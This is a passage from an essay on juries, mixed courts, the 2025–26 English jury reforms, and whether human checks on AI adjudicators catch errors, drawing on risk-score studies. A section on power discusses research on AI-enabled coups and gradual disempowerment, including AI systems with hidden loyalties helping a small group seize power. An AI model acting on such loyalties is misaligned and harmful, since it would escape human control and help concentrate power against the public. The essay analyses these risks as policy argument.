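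The extra acquittals were not necessarily resistance to unjust prosecutions. Judges and juries tended to disagree when the evidence was fairly balanced. Kalven and Zeisel proposed that close evidence frees jurors to give weight to their sympathies, which they called the liberation hypothesis. These jurors may not feel any conflict with the law. Some jurors may also have had a higher standard for "beyond reasonable doubt" than a judge who had seen hundreds of defendants, and others were presumably wrong. The study can't separate these possibilities because it had no independent record of who was guilty.

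It also relied on judges who volunteered, and on their own accounts of what they would have done. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the work with a smaller sample of more than 300 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, using the jurors' views of the evidence as well as the judge's. Judges and juries agreed in about three-quarters of cases, essentially the same rate as in the 1950s, and judges were again more willing to convict on evidence of middling strength. Juries had become far more diverse over those nearly fifty years, so the stability of the result is some reason to trust it. Hans and colleagues also report substantial agreement in South Korea, where the jury only advises the judge, and in the Argentine province of Neuquén.

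### Lay judges in mixed courts

Professional judges dominate mixed courts in practice, although these courts ought to offer both legal knowledge and an outside view. Hans and colleagues cite several studies in which lay judges rarely disagreed with the professionals, and call the modest role of lay judges "disturbing".

A 1972 study by Casper and Zeisel found that lay judges in Germany rarely affected verdicts on guilt, though they had some influence on sentences. This is partly because the professional judge runs the hearing and has usually read the case file, while the lay judges generally have not. An arbitrator who starts from a machine's summary faces a related difficulty. Lay judges speak up more when they know the subject of the case or when the professional judge invites them to. Hans and colleagues suggest having the lay judges give their views first, or discuss the case among themselves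 before the professional judges join in. Both changes would be easy to make, but their effects still need testing.

Japan introduced its mixed courts in 2009, after wrongful convictions in death penalty cases and a conviction rate of nearly 100%. Six citizens and three professional judges decide serious criminal cases by majority, and the majority must include at least one professional. The citizens therefore cannot convict anyone on their own, but any five of them can prevent a conviction. Yet the conviction rate has never dropped below 98%.

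The high conviction rate alone can't show whether Japan's lay judges restrain officials, because a check can also work before anyone votes. If prosecutors expected citizens to be harder to persuade, they might drop their weaker cases, and the conviction rate would stay high even though the reform had protected people. Testing this would require looking at the cases prosecutors decided not to bring.

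Sweden has the best evidence on whether lay judges' politics affect results. Political parties nominate the lay judges there, and a typical criminal case in a district court is decided by three of them and one professional judge, each with one vote. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2019), in *Politics in the Courtroom*, studied the court in Gothenburg, which assigned lay judges to cases more or less at random, so any systematic difference in outcomes between panels should come from the lay judges, not the cases. Defendants with Arabic-sounding names were substantially more likely to be convicted when the panel included a member of the far-right Sweden Democrats. Convictions in cases with a female victim rose when the panel included a Left Party member. Lay judges from these parties also moved their more centrist colleagues towards their positions.

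Swedish lay judges do change results, sometimes for indefensible reasons. The Swedish study is a useful correction to the German one because it found influence that a count of open disagreements might have mostly missed. A lay judge can change a colleague's mind during the discussion, and the panel will still record a unanimous vote.

The Swedish results also show why the method of selection matters. Random selection doesn't remove jurors' politics, but it keeps parties from choosing jurors for their politics. In Germany, communities are supposed to draw up the lists of candidates for lay judge, but in practice parties propose them. Courts then tend to reappoint people with "a judge-like social background and attitude" (Stefan Machura, quoted by Hans and colleagues). A lay judge who hopes for another term therefore has some of the same incentives as an official.

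When lay people and professionals openly disagree, the lay people are usually more lenient. This was true in the mixed courts of Córdoba in Argentina, where eight citizens sit with three professionals and can outvote them, though more than three-quarters of verdicts were unanimous. An older English study also found that lay magistrates gave more lenient sentences than professional magistrates.

### What the defenders have to answer

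In September 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black 14-year-old. The men later admitted the killing in a paid magazine interview. The same rules that protected Ponting also protected them: the jury gave no reasons, no judge could overrule its verdict, and they could not be tried again after the acquittal.

One reply is that this was not really a jury of citizens, because Mississippi kept Black people off its juries. That reply has considerable merit. If random selection makes a jury independent, a jury that excludes much of the population has a weaker claim to independence. But the exclusion has not entirely ended. American lawyers can still remove some jurors without giving a reason, and one study of death penalty cases cited by Hans and colleagues found that they removed Black jurors 2.5 times as often as white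 ones. Even a perfectly representative jury could share its community's prejudices. Jury equity can therefore lead to good or bad acquittals, and anyone who defends it has to accept some bad ones in order to keep the good ones.

Juries can also fail in the opposite direction. They convicted some of the Post Office managers whom prosecutors had accused using evidence from faulty accounting software. Juries check officials by doubting their evidence, so they offer little protection when jurors don't know there is reason to doubt it.

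Many European lawyers are troubled that juries do not give reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights did not require them to, but it said that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Spanish jurors write an explanation with the help of a legally trained clerk, and Russian jurors answer detailed questions. France has required reasons since 2011. Requiring reasons would expose some prejudice and some plain mistakes. It would also make jury equity much harder, because a jury could hardly write that Ponting had broken the law but should be acquitted anyway. The requirement would therefore improve accuracy in ordinary cases but could weaken the jury in rare political ones. How one values it depends on which function of the jury one thinks is more important.

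The most serious weakness of juries as a check is that they decide few cases. In England, nearly all criminal cases stay with magistrates, who sit without a jury. In the United States, plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence, have largely replaced jury trials. The Pew Research Center found that only about 2% of federal defendants went to trial in 2018.

Prosecutors can bring this about without breaking any rule. If a defendant thinks a jury would convict with probability p and the sentence after a trial would be T years, pleading guilty gives a shorter sentence on average whenever the offer is below p × T. With an even chance of acquittal and a ten-year sentence after conviction, that is any offer below five years. A prosecutor who offers two will probably get a guilty plea, and the calculation is much the same for an innocent defendant as for a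 guilty one. The jury still has some influence, since p depends on what jurors would do and a prosecutor with a hopeless case has to make a better offer, but the threat of a heavy sentence can outweigh that influence.

### The English dispute over jury trials

The time jury trials take became a political question in England in 2025. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), a record of nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in 2026, and almost a third had been waiting for at least a year. Long delays are also unjust, because witnesses forget, victims give up, and some defendants wait in prison without having been convicted.

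Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, reviewed the criminal courts at the government's request and reported in July 2025. According to JUSTICE, which opposes restricting juries, he proposed that a judge and two magistrates replace the jury in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. A judge would sit alone in some serious and complex cases, such as fraud. Leveson estimated that trials without a jury would be at least a fifth shorter.

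In December 2025 David Lammy, then Justice Secretary, went further than Leveson and proposed that a judge sit alone, without two magistrates, in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. Two magistrates can outvote a judge, so Leveson's bench would have kept some lay control, but research on mixed courts suggests that the magistrates would not have outvoted the judge very often.

Opponents included much of the legal profession and many of the government's own MPs. They blamed the backlog on years of underfunding and closed courtrooms, not on juries. They could also cite Lammy's own 2017 review of how the courts treated ethnic minorities, in which he found that juries convicted defendants of different ethnic groups at similar rates and called juries a success story.

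The government put the plan into the Courts and Tribunals Bill, introduced in February 2026. On 4 October Alex Norris, the new Justice Secretary, withdrew the plan, saying he had "heard the strength of feeling". This was a victory for juries, as The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) and other news reports presented it, but the bill still restricts juries in three ways.

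First, judges will be able to hear "technical and lengthy" fraud and financial cases without a jury, which is close to what Leveson recommended. This could spare jurors trials that can last for months and demand a great deal from them. The objection is that financial cases are no less likely than others to involve an overzealous prosecutor.

The second restriction affects far more people. Many offences of middling seriousness, including theft and most fraud, are "either-way" offences, which magistrates or the Crown Court can try. Defendants can currently insist on the Crown Court, and therefore on a jury. Under the bill, the court will decide where they are tried. The ministry says this will stop people accused of fairly minor crimes from choosing a jury to "game the system".

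Third, ministers will be able to raise the longest sentence magistrates can give from 12 months to 18 or 24. This will let magistrates keep cases they now have to send to the Crown Court.

The bill also restricts appeals from magistrates' courts. A convicted defendant currently has the right to have the whole case heard again in the Crown Court. According to JUSTICE, the defendant would need permission to appeal under the bill, and the Crown Court would consider only the issues for which it had granted permission. JUSTICE objects in *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* that the government is going beyond what Leveson recommended.

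These changes reinforce one another, as Reid's imaginary fraud charge shows. Today she could choose a jury, or go before magistrates and have a full rehearing if they convicted her. Under the bill, the magistrates could keep her case against her wishes and sentence her to a longer term than they can now, and she would need permission to appeal. She would lose her rights to a jury and to a fresh hearing, even though ministers had dropped the plan for judge-alone trials that caused most of the protest. Blackstone's worry about gradual erosion fits these changes better than it fits the plan they dropped.

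Citizens would still have a role, since most magistrates are lay people. If two or three of them heard Reid's case, they would have no professional judge to defer to, although a legal adviser would help them with the law. But magistrates volunteer and serve for years, while the constitutional claim depends on random selection and brief service. Hans and colleagues also report that magistrates remain unrepresentative of the population. There may be too few of them as well. The House of Commons Justice Committee welcomed the withdrawal but said that ministers must show they can deliver their plan to expand the magistrates' courts, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*.

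The government has promised that an independent reviewer will look at how the changes affect ethnic minorities. UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) records that the Commons finished with the bill on 13 October and that the Lords reached its report stage, when members can vote on detailed amendments, on 1 December. The Lords had not held the third reading by 2 December, and the Commons would have to consider any Lords amendments before the bill could become law.

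## Why should the check on an AI adjudicator be human?

The jurors who acquitted Clive Ponting probably followed the Official Secrets Act less closely than a good machine would have, so people who admire their verdict must have some reason other than accuracy. We can test such reasons by assuming that the machine decides better and asking which arguments for a human still hold.

Suppose an AI adjudicator convicts 1% of innocent defendants and juries convict 3%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates. Out of a thousand innocent defendants, juries would convict 20 more than the AI. Anyone who still wants a human has to justify those extra convictions.

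The law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept this challenge in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think the usual defence of human involvement, that people catch disastrous errors machines miss, is plausible now but will weaken as the technology improves. Huq, another law professor, doubts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that any argument justifies a general right to have a person decide.

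### Judges who could end up in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, whoever decides about other people should be open to the same kind of decision.
2. A machine cannot go to prison or lose the benefit it lives on.
3. So a machine should not decide such cases, even if it would decide them more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this openness role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts Anna Reid of benefit fraud could face a similar charge next year, and knowing this should make the juror take more care. They admit that this was not really why juries developed. They also accept the odd-sounding consequence that the law will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants.

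The principle supports some human adjudicators much better than others. A well-paid judge could in theory need PIP but probably never will, whereas the disability member of Reid's tribunal may already claim it. It is also not always good for adjudicators to see themselves in the defendant's place. The jurors who acquitted Emmett Till's killers could presumably see themselves in the killers' place quite easily, but were much less likely to see themselves in Till's.

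Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, it guards against the risk that people who could never face prosecution would be careless with everyone else's liberty. A machine has no privileges to protect, so this risk may not arise. Role-reversibility could then be essential for human judges but unnecessary for AI judges.

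This seems right about the machine, but the people who choose and instruct it do have privileges. If ministers write the instructions for a system that decides only poor people's claims, the danger returns. One remedy would be to send the ministers' own tax disputes through the same system, which would not require a human judge.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that role-reversibility matters whatever its results. They later called it a "deontic" reason, one that holds as a matter of duty. But if Reid is innocent and knows that the machine is a third as likely to convict her, she will surely prefer it. It would be strange to refuse her the machine out of respect for her as an equal.

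### Someone to answer for the punishment

In the 2026 film *Mercy*, an AI judge will execute the hero unless he can bring his "guilt score" down from 97.5% to 92%. Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026), uses the film to argue that only people should decide guilt:

1. Punishing someone is a grave act, and whoever does it must take responsibility for it, including for the chance of being wrong.
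2. Taking responsibility means feeling the weight of the decision and living with its consequences.
3. A machine can do neither, so a finding of guilt must come from people.

Chakravarti, who studies juries, objects that a score measures only how much doubt there is. Jurors also have to consider what kind of doubt they have. If a key witness contradicted herself, they may need to talk it through again. But if nobody saw the defendant near the scene, more talk won't help and they should acquit.

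The argument draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces "reasonable doubt" back to the Middle Ages. Christian jurors were afraid to judge and punish because they believed those tasks belonged to God. By the 1700s courts had turned this hesitation into a formal standard. Whitman suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict also gave jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people could share the burden.

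This history partly undermines the argument, because a rule that spreads the blame among twelve people makes responsibility easier to escape as well as to bear. English jurors may well feel responsible for a verdict, but they are hardly accountable for it, because they decide in secret and so never have to justify it to the person they convict.

A defender of AI adjudicators can also argue that the people who deploy the machine are responsible for what it does. The *Social Security Act* already takes this approach to computers that decide benefit claims. Huq makes the related point that people choose the training data and the outcome to predict, so human judgment enters long before the machine decides a case.

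But those people make choices about thousands of cases in advance, and none of them ever considers Reid. This may not matter much for her benefit claim, since a refusal need not imply that she has done anything wrong, but a conviction does imply that. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's condemnation as well as causing hardship. It is hard to see how a community could condemn Reid if none of its members had thought about what she did. This is probably the best version of the argument from responsibility, but it applies only to punishment, and it allows a machine to help establish the facts.

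### Mercy and equity

Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), distinguish the ideal of "equitable justice", in which judges use moral discretion to fit the decision to the case, from that of "codified justice", which puts standard answers ahead of discretion. They predict that AI adjudication will move the law towards codified justice, because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. They expect the effect to be greatest in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people value discretion most.

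If they are right, there is an argument for keeping a human:

1. Any rule will sometimes produce an injustice that its authors did not foresee.
2. A decent legal system needs someone who can depart from the rule when that happens.
3. An AI adjudicator will apply the rule anyway.
4. So the system needs a human as well.

A rule might refuse every claim whose form arrives late, with no exceptions. If a claimant's form were late because she had spent the month in hospital, nearly everyone would want an official to accept it.

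The claim about machines is the doubtful step. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, models set legal rules aside when told to decide according to justice, so a designer could presumably tell a model to apply the deadline except where that would be plainly unfair. The model might do this clumsily, but the experiments don't show that it is impossible.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, claim that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. They trace the idea through Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca, and argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They would presumably say that a machine instructed to go easy on sick defendants is only applying a longer rule.

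Their claim is more plausible for mercy than for equity. Equity, in Aristotle's sense, corrects a rule where whoever wrote it would have wanted an exception, as with Reid's form. Some corrections are better than others, so a machine could in principle learn to make the better ones. Mercy spares someone a penalty that a good rule rightly imposes. Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy, and concludes that the hope for it cannot support a right to a human decision. That is a good objection to an individual right, but a legal system can still keep a place for mercy that no defendant may demand, as most do with pardons.

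Some lawyers don't want adjudicators to bend rules at all. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) describes an imagined new country in which elected people write the laws and a language model applies them. The model can also give advice beforehand, which would help Reid, because she could find out whether a few hours' work in a charity shop would affect her benefit before she took it on. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written, have to welcome such a system. The argument doesn't apply to anyone who thinks judges should sometimes soften a law. Kieffaber is also one of the people behind the automated arbitrator Arbitrus.

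A better reason to be wary of discretion is that judges use it unevenly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Huq, who treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm, reports that differences between judges then rose sharply and in some places almost doubled. According to one study, a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. Huq concedes that such disparities might reflect relevant differences between defendants, but doubts that they do.

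Mercy therefore seems worth keeping, but someone other than the first decision-maker could provide it by relieving harsh results afterwards. If only a few people had this power, it would be easier to check whether they were treating similar cases alike.

### Officials who refuse

The arguments so far concern justice to the person in the case. The argument from power is about everyone else:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, including prosecutors, judges, jurors and clerks.
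2. Some of those people will refuse a plainly unjust order, and rulers have to allow for this.
3. A machine that obeys whoever controls it will not refuse.
4. Replacing the people with machines therefore removes a limit on rulers.

The American grand jurors who refused to indict in 2025 and 2026 are examples of such people. This argument is about the exceptional year when someone tries to misuse the courts, so an AI's accuracy in ordinary cases doesn't answer it.

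In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states serve human interests partly because they depend on people to function. As AI takes over the work, that dependence fades, and formal controls such as voting may weaken too. This could happen without anyone planning it, for example if a ministry had a good reason to replace its tribunal clerks with AI one year and another good reason to replace its judges a few years later.

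*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, deals with deliberate seizures of power. In the past, people who tried to seize a state needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems can do those jobs, a small group may no longer need that human cooperation, especially if the systems are loyal to a leader or have hidden loyalties. An AI court under such a group's control could make the group's orders look legal.

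The most serious reply draws on Forethought's own proposed remedies, which include building AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Human officials have carried out many unjust orders, and an AI adjudicator of this kind might refuse an unlawful order more reliably than an official with a mortgage and a family to support.

But copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

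1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If 20 copies of one model replace them and either all comply or all refuse, the chance stays at 5%. Real officials are not independent either, since fear spreads among them. A minister can also look for someone more obliging, as prosecutors did when they took the Letitia James case to another grand jury. But a ruler has to find and replace each reluctant person, whereas anyone who controls the model's instructions can make every copy comply at once.

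A review in the online law journal Jotwell of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's article notes that authoritarian legal systems are among the most enthusiastic about automated judgment. This fits the argument, though central governments may also have the less sinister aim of stopping local judges from taking bribes. Automation could reduce both corruption and resistance.

Huq takes the worry about power seriously. Machines make each use of state power easier, so requiring human involvement can restrain the state. Huq gives the example of drones that kill without a human decision. But Huq doubts that an individual right to human involvement would do much. Isolated people under pressure from the state are poorly placed to change the balance of power by using such a right, and for half a century governments have used plea bargaining and other means to get around criminal defendants' procedural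 rights. Huq would rather break up concentrated power directly.

This is a strong objection to a right that works only when individuals claim it. It is weaker against a rule that certain orders cannot take effect until independent people agree, because that rule applies whether or not a frightened defendant asks for it. Of the four arguments, this one seems the hardest to answer by making the machine more accurate.

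### Judging the machine by its results

Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would have to use sound data and meet the industry's normal standards. Huq leaves the details of due process, privacy and equality for further work.

Catherine Taylor's case shows the difference between the two rights. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly failed her. Nobody discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq concludes that Taylor was owed a better system, whereas most people would conclude that everyone in her position should be able to reach such a person. Even criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions, and human review of every refusal could introduce new mistakes as well as correct old ones. Whether it does is a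 question of evidence, but Huq is surely right that one corrected error cannot settle it.

Huq also denies that people always treat claimants with more dignity than machines do. Reid may have to describe how she manages in the bathroom to three strangers, one of whom may take a dislike to her, and she might well find it easier to tell a machine.

Another common complaint is that machines judge people by statistics instead of as individuals. Suppose that 90% of claimants with Reid's pattern of bank payments have lied about their health. That figure might be as reliable as a neighbour who says he saw Reid carrying crates. But the neighbour's evidence depends on what Reid did, while the statistic would be the same even if she were honest. Huq accepts that punishing people on such statistics would weaken deterrence, because honesty would not protect anyone. However, this objection applies to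 statistical evidence whether a human or a machine relies on it, and a language model can also read individual evidence such as the neighbour's statement.

Huq's conclusion was about tools that make predictions in bulk, such as who will miss a court date. Huq thought machines were unsuitable, then and for the foreseeable future, for decisions with a moral element, which excluded most trials from the argument. That limit was technical, though, and language models now give moral judgments on request. Keeping Huq's boundary today requires either evidence that the models judge badly or a reason of principle like those above.

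Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would go much further and accept an AI as a full judge, provided its written opinions regularly beat those of human judges in competitions and it is secure against hacking. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), a panel of people would compare the opinions. How the AI produced them would not matter. Volokh sees little reason to prefer human judges if the AI's work is better.

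The test fairly treats human and AI judges alike, since we can't observe a human judge's thinking directly either. Machines may be close to passing it. The law professors in the blinded study that Ho and Martin describe usually preferred the AI's answers, although a short answer to a common problem is easier to write than a judgment.

But a persuasive opinion can still be wrong, as the markers of the Polish exam noticed when they read the models' answers closely. An opinion may also describe the facts in a way that makes its conclusion look inevitable, so a panel would need the whole case file to judge it fairly. The test also barely addresses the argument from power. A model could win every competition and then be given new instructions by a minister. Volokh's security condition covers hackers, but the minister may be the system's lawful owner.

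### Do people think a robot judge is unfair?

Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, gives a more practical reason for human judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reported in June 2026 that he thinks people will be less willing to accept a decision against them if it comes from a machine. This matters because people who think a legal process is fair seem more willing to obey its decisions, although some researchers have recently challenged that finding.

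*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested a similar claim in two experiments. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man, John Smith, who was seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, asking for bail on a drugs charge, or awaiting sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every story. Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an ordinary person could understand how each factor had affected the result. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

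The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The results were much the same.

| Average change in fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated the algorithm about half a point less fair than a human. In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised perceived fairness about as much as having a human decider did (0.29 + 0.30 ≈ 0.58, before rounding). Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither.

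That comparison favours the algorithm, because a hearing also improved the ratings of human judges. The gap between human and algorithm ratings was about 0.65 when both held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, though this difference was not statistically significant. A machine can therefore match a hurried official who decides from the papers alone, but it did not match a judge who listened and explained. For Reid, the useful comparison may be between a machine that hears everyone and a tribunal that hears only the few people who reach it.

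The gap was not noticeably larger for manslaughter than for the camera arbitration, which is surprising if people think only a human should punish. The type of case mattered more than the type of decider. With a human in charge, people rated the bail and sentencing procedures more than a point higher than the camera arbitration. Chen and colleagues suggest that distrust of arbitration could explain this, but they did not set out to test it.

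They also examined why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for roughly 29% of the gap, and doubts about whether it had considered everything for another 27%. The belief that it did not understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the feeling that he had no voice for only 2%. These shares rest on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. But if the shares are roughly right, much of the gap could close as people learn that the machines are accurate.

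The participants were all American and were reading about someone else's misfortune, and the experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot. Even in a larger sample, people might rate an unfair procedure as fair. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a government could hold hearings that never change a result and issue soothing but false explanations. Sumption's objection is a good reason to introduce AI adjudicators carefully, but it depends on attitudes that may change and that governments can manipulate.

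### Deciding every case, or being able to say no

Of the arguments here, only role-reversibility and responsibility require people to decide every case. Both are most convincing where the state punishes someone. Even then, the people do not need the power to convict on their own. Suppose Reid goes to prison only if the machine and a jury both find her guilty. An innocent defendant is then convicted only when both are wrong, so the rate of wrongful convictions cannot exceed the machine's one in a hundred. The 20 extra wrongful convictions disappear. However, more guilty people go free, and wrongful acquittals have victims too, as in the Till case.

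Mercy and equity require only a person who can set aside a harsh result. That person doesn't have to see every file, but claimants must be able to reach them easily, because someone as ill as Reid may not manage a long appeal.

Under the argument from power, too, the human check only has to consist of people who can say no, but they must meet stricter conditions. There must be too many of them for a minister to replace those who refuse, and they must be able to act before the order takes effect. The government must not choose which cases they see. A defendant's right to insist on a jury meets these conditions fairly well, because the target of a political prosecution has a strong reason to use it.

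A machine could make the first decision on Reid's benefit claim without violating most of these principles, provided that an independent person could overturn it. If she stood trial for fraud, a machine should not be able to convict her unless a jury agreed. Both safeguards depend on people noticing when the machine is wrong.

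## Does a human who must approve the machine's decision catch its errors?

Suppose a machine drafts every PIP decision for the department, and a case manager must approve or change each draft before it takes effect. The case manager will correct some of the machine's mistakes but will also reject some drafts that were right. Any departure from the machine's recommendation is an override, and the approval step makes decisions more accurate only if the overrides that correct a wrong draft outnumber those that replace a right one with a wrong decision.

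Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review then helps only if

f < c × e / (1 − e)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine drafts decisions on 10,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong. That makes 400 wrong drafts and 9,600 right ones. A case manager who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 160 claims, but if the same case manager also wrongly overrides 3% of the right drafts, that adds 288 errors. The department can truthfully say that its staff corrected 160 of the machine's errors, yet it ends up with 528 wrong decisions instead of 400.

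With c at 40%, review would help only if f stayed below about 1.7%. If the machine improved to a 1% error rate, f would have to stay below about 0.4%, or roughly one right draft in 250. It therefore becomes harder for a reviewer to add accuracy as the machine improves. This assumes that c stays the same, but it may well fall, because rare errors are easy to miss.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a department might weigh them differently. A wrongful refusal probably harms Anna Reid more than a wrongful award harms taxpayers. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, a reviewer who only changes refusals to awards does more good than harm if more than a quarter of those changes are right. The formula also assumes that each case has a right answer, which is often doubtful in sentencing.

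### Judges and risk scores

Most of the field evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges see a risk score and can ignore it. The scoring tools are far simpler than current AI models, so the studies are better evidence of how judges treat advice than of how good the advice could be.

The best-designed study was in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases the defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. Researchers showed the judge the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), this was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

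In such a trial, nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem, because both halves of the trial should contain the same share of defendants who would have behaved well. If fewer of those defendants received a signature bond in one half, the judge must have demanded cash from more of them unnecessarily.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this reasoning to analyse interim data from 1,891 cases. Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of the cases in which the judge saw it and about 70% of those in which the judge did not. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so figures for how often reviewers "follow" a machine can overstate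 its influence on them.

This judge seems to have been right not to follow the tool more closely. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, which was also harsher than the judge.

However, only one judge took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that a judge who sees a score in half the cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike, and might rely on it more if it came with every file. The paper also models a judge who trusts the advice less after seeing it fail. This model implies that reviewers of a more accurate machine will trust it more if they rarely see a mistake, so c could fall at the same time as e.

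A larger study looked at bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city that had used a risk tool for years. The law there required them to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, so a decision could be right or wrong in a fairly clear sense. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations, including more than half of its recommendations to detain someone.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether these overrides helped. Lenient judges will see more misconduct than strict ones because they release more people, so the researchers compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same proportion of defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. On average,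 the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, in similar cases, and had similar politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better by using facts that the algorithm did not have (the U in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation). In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances when deciding on bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, becoming much more likely to detain other defendants who posed little risk.

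These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. More of them might have beaten the algorithm if they had spent longer with each defendant, but the study cannot show this.

### When is an override a mistake?

If overrides do more harm than good, the obvious alternative is to let the algorithm decide. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated this for pretrial release in New York City and estimated, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that an algorithm could cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. The real judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses.

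The simulation used a more sophisticated model than most courts have, and it didn't allow anyone to overrule the model. Results in Virginia were much less encouraging. In the early 2000s the state began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nearly identical offenders just on either side of the cutoff for a "low-risk" recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, so the score influenced judges. But fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to prison received one. Overall, imprisonment did not fall, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

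Part of the explanation is that the judges were lenient toward young people. Young offenders reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. When judges were free to depart from it, the rise was 4 points. In a later version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

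Some of what researchers count as bad overrides may be mercy. A judge who spared a high-risk 19-year-old probably misjudged the risk of reoffending, but perhaps not how much a 19-year-old deserves to suffer. Mercy is less likely to explain the results from the mid-Atlantic city, where the law did not allow bail judges to consider what a defendant deserves, and where Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, races and charges.

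The same freedom also allowed racial disparity, which is much harder to defend. In the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

### Blind acceptance or too many overrides?

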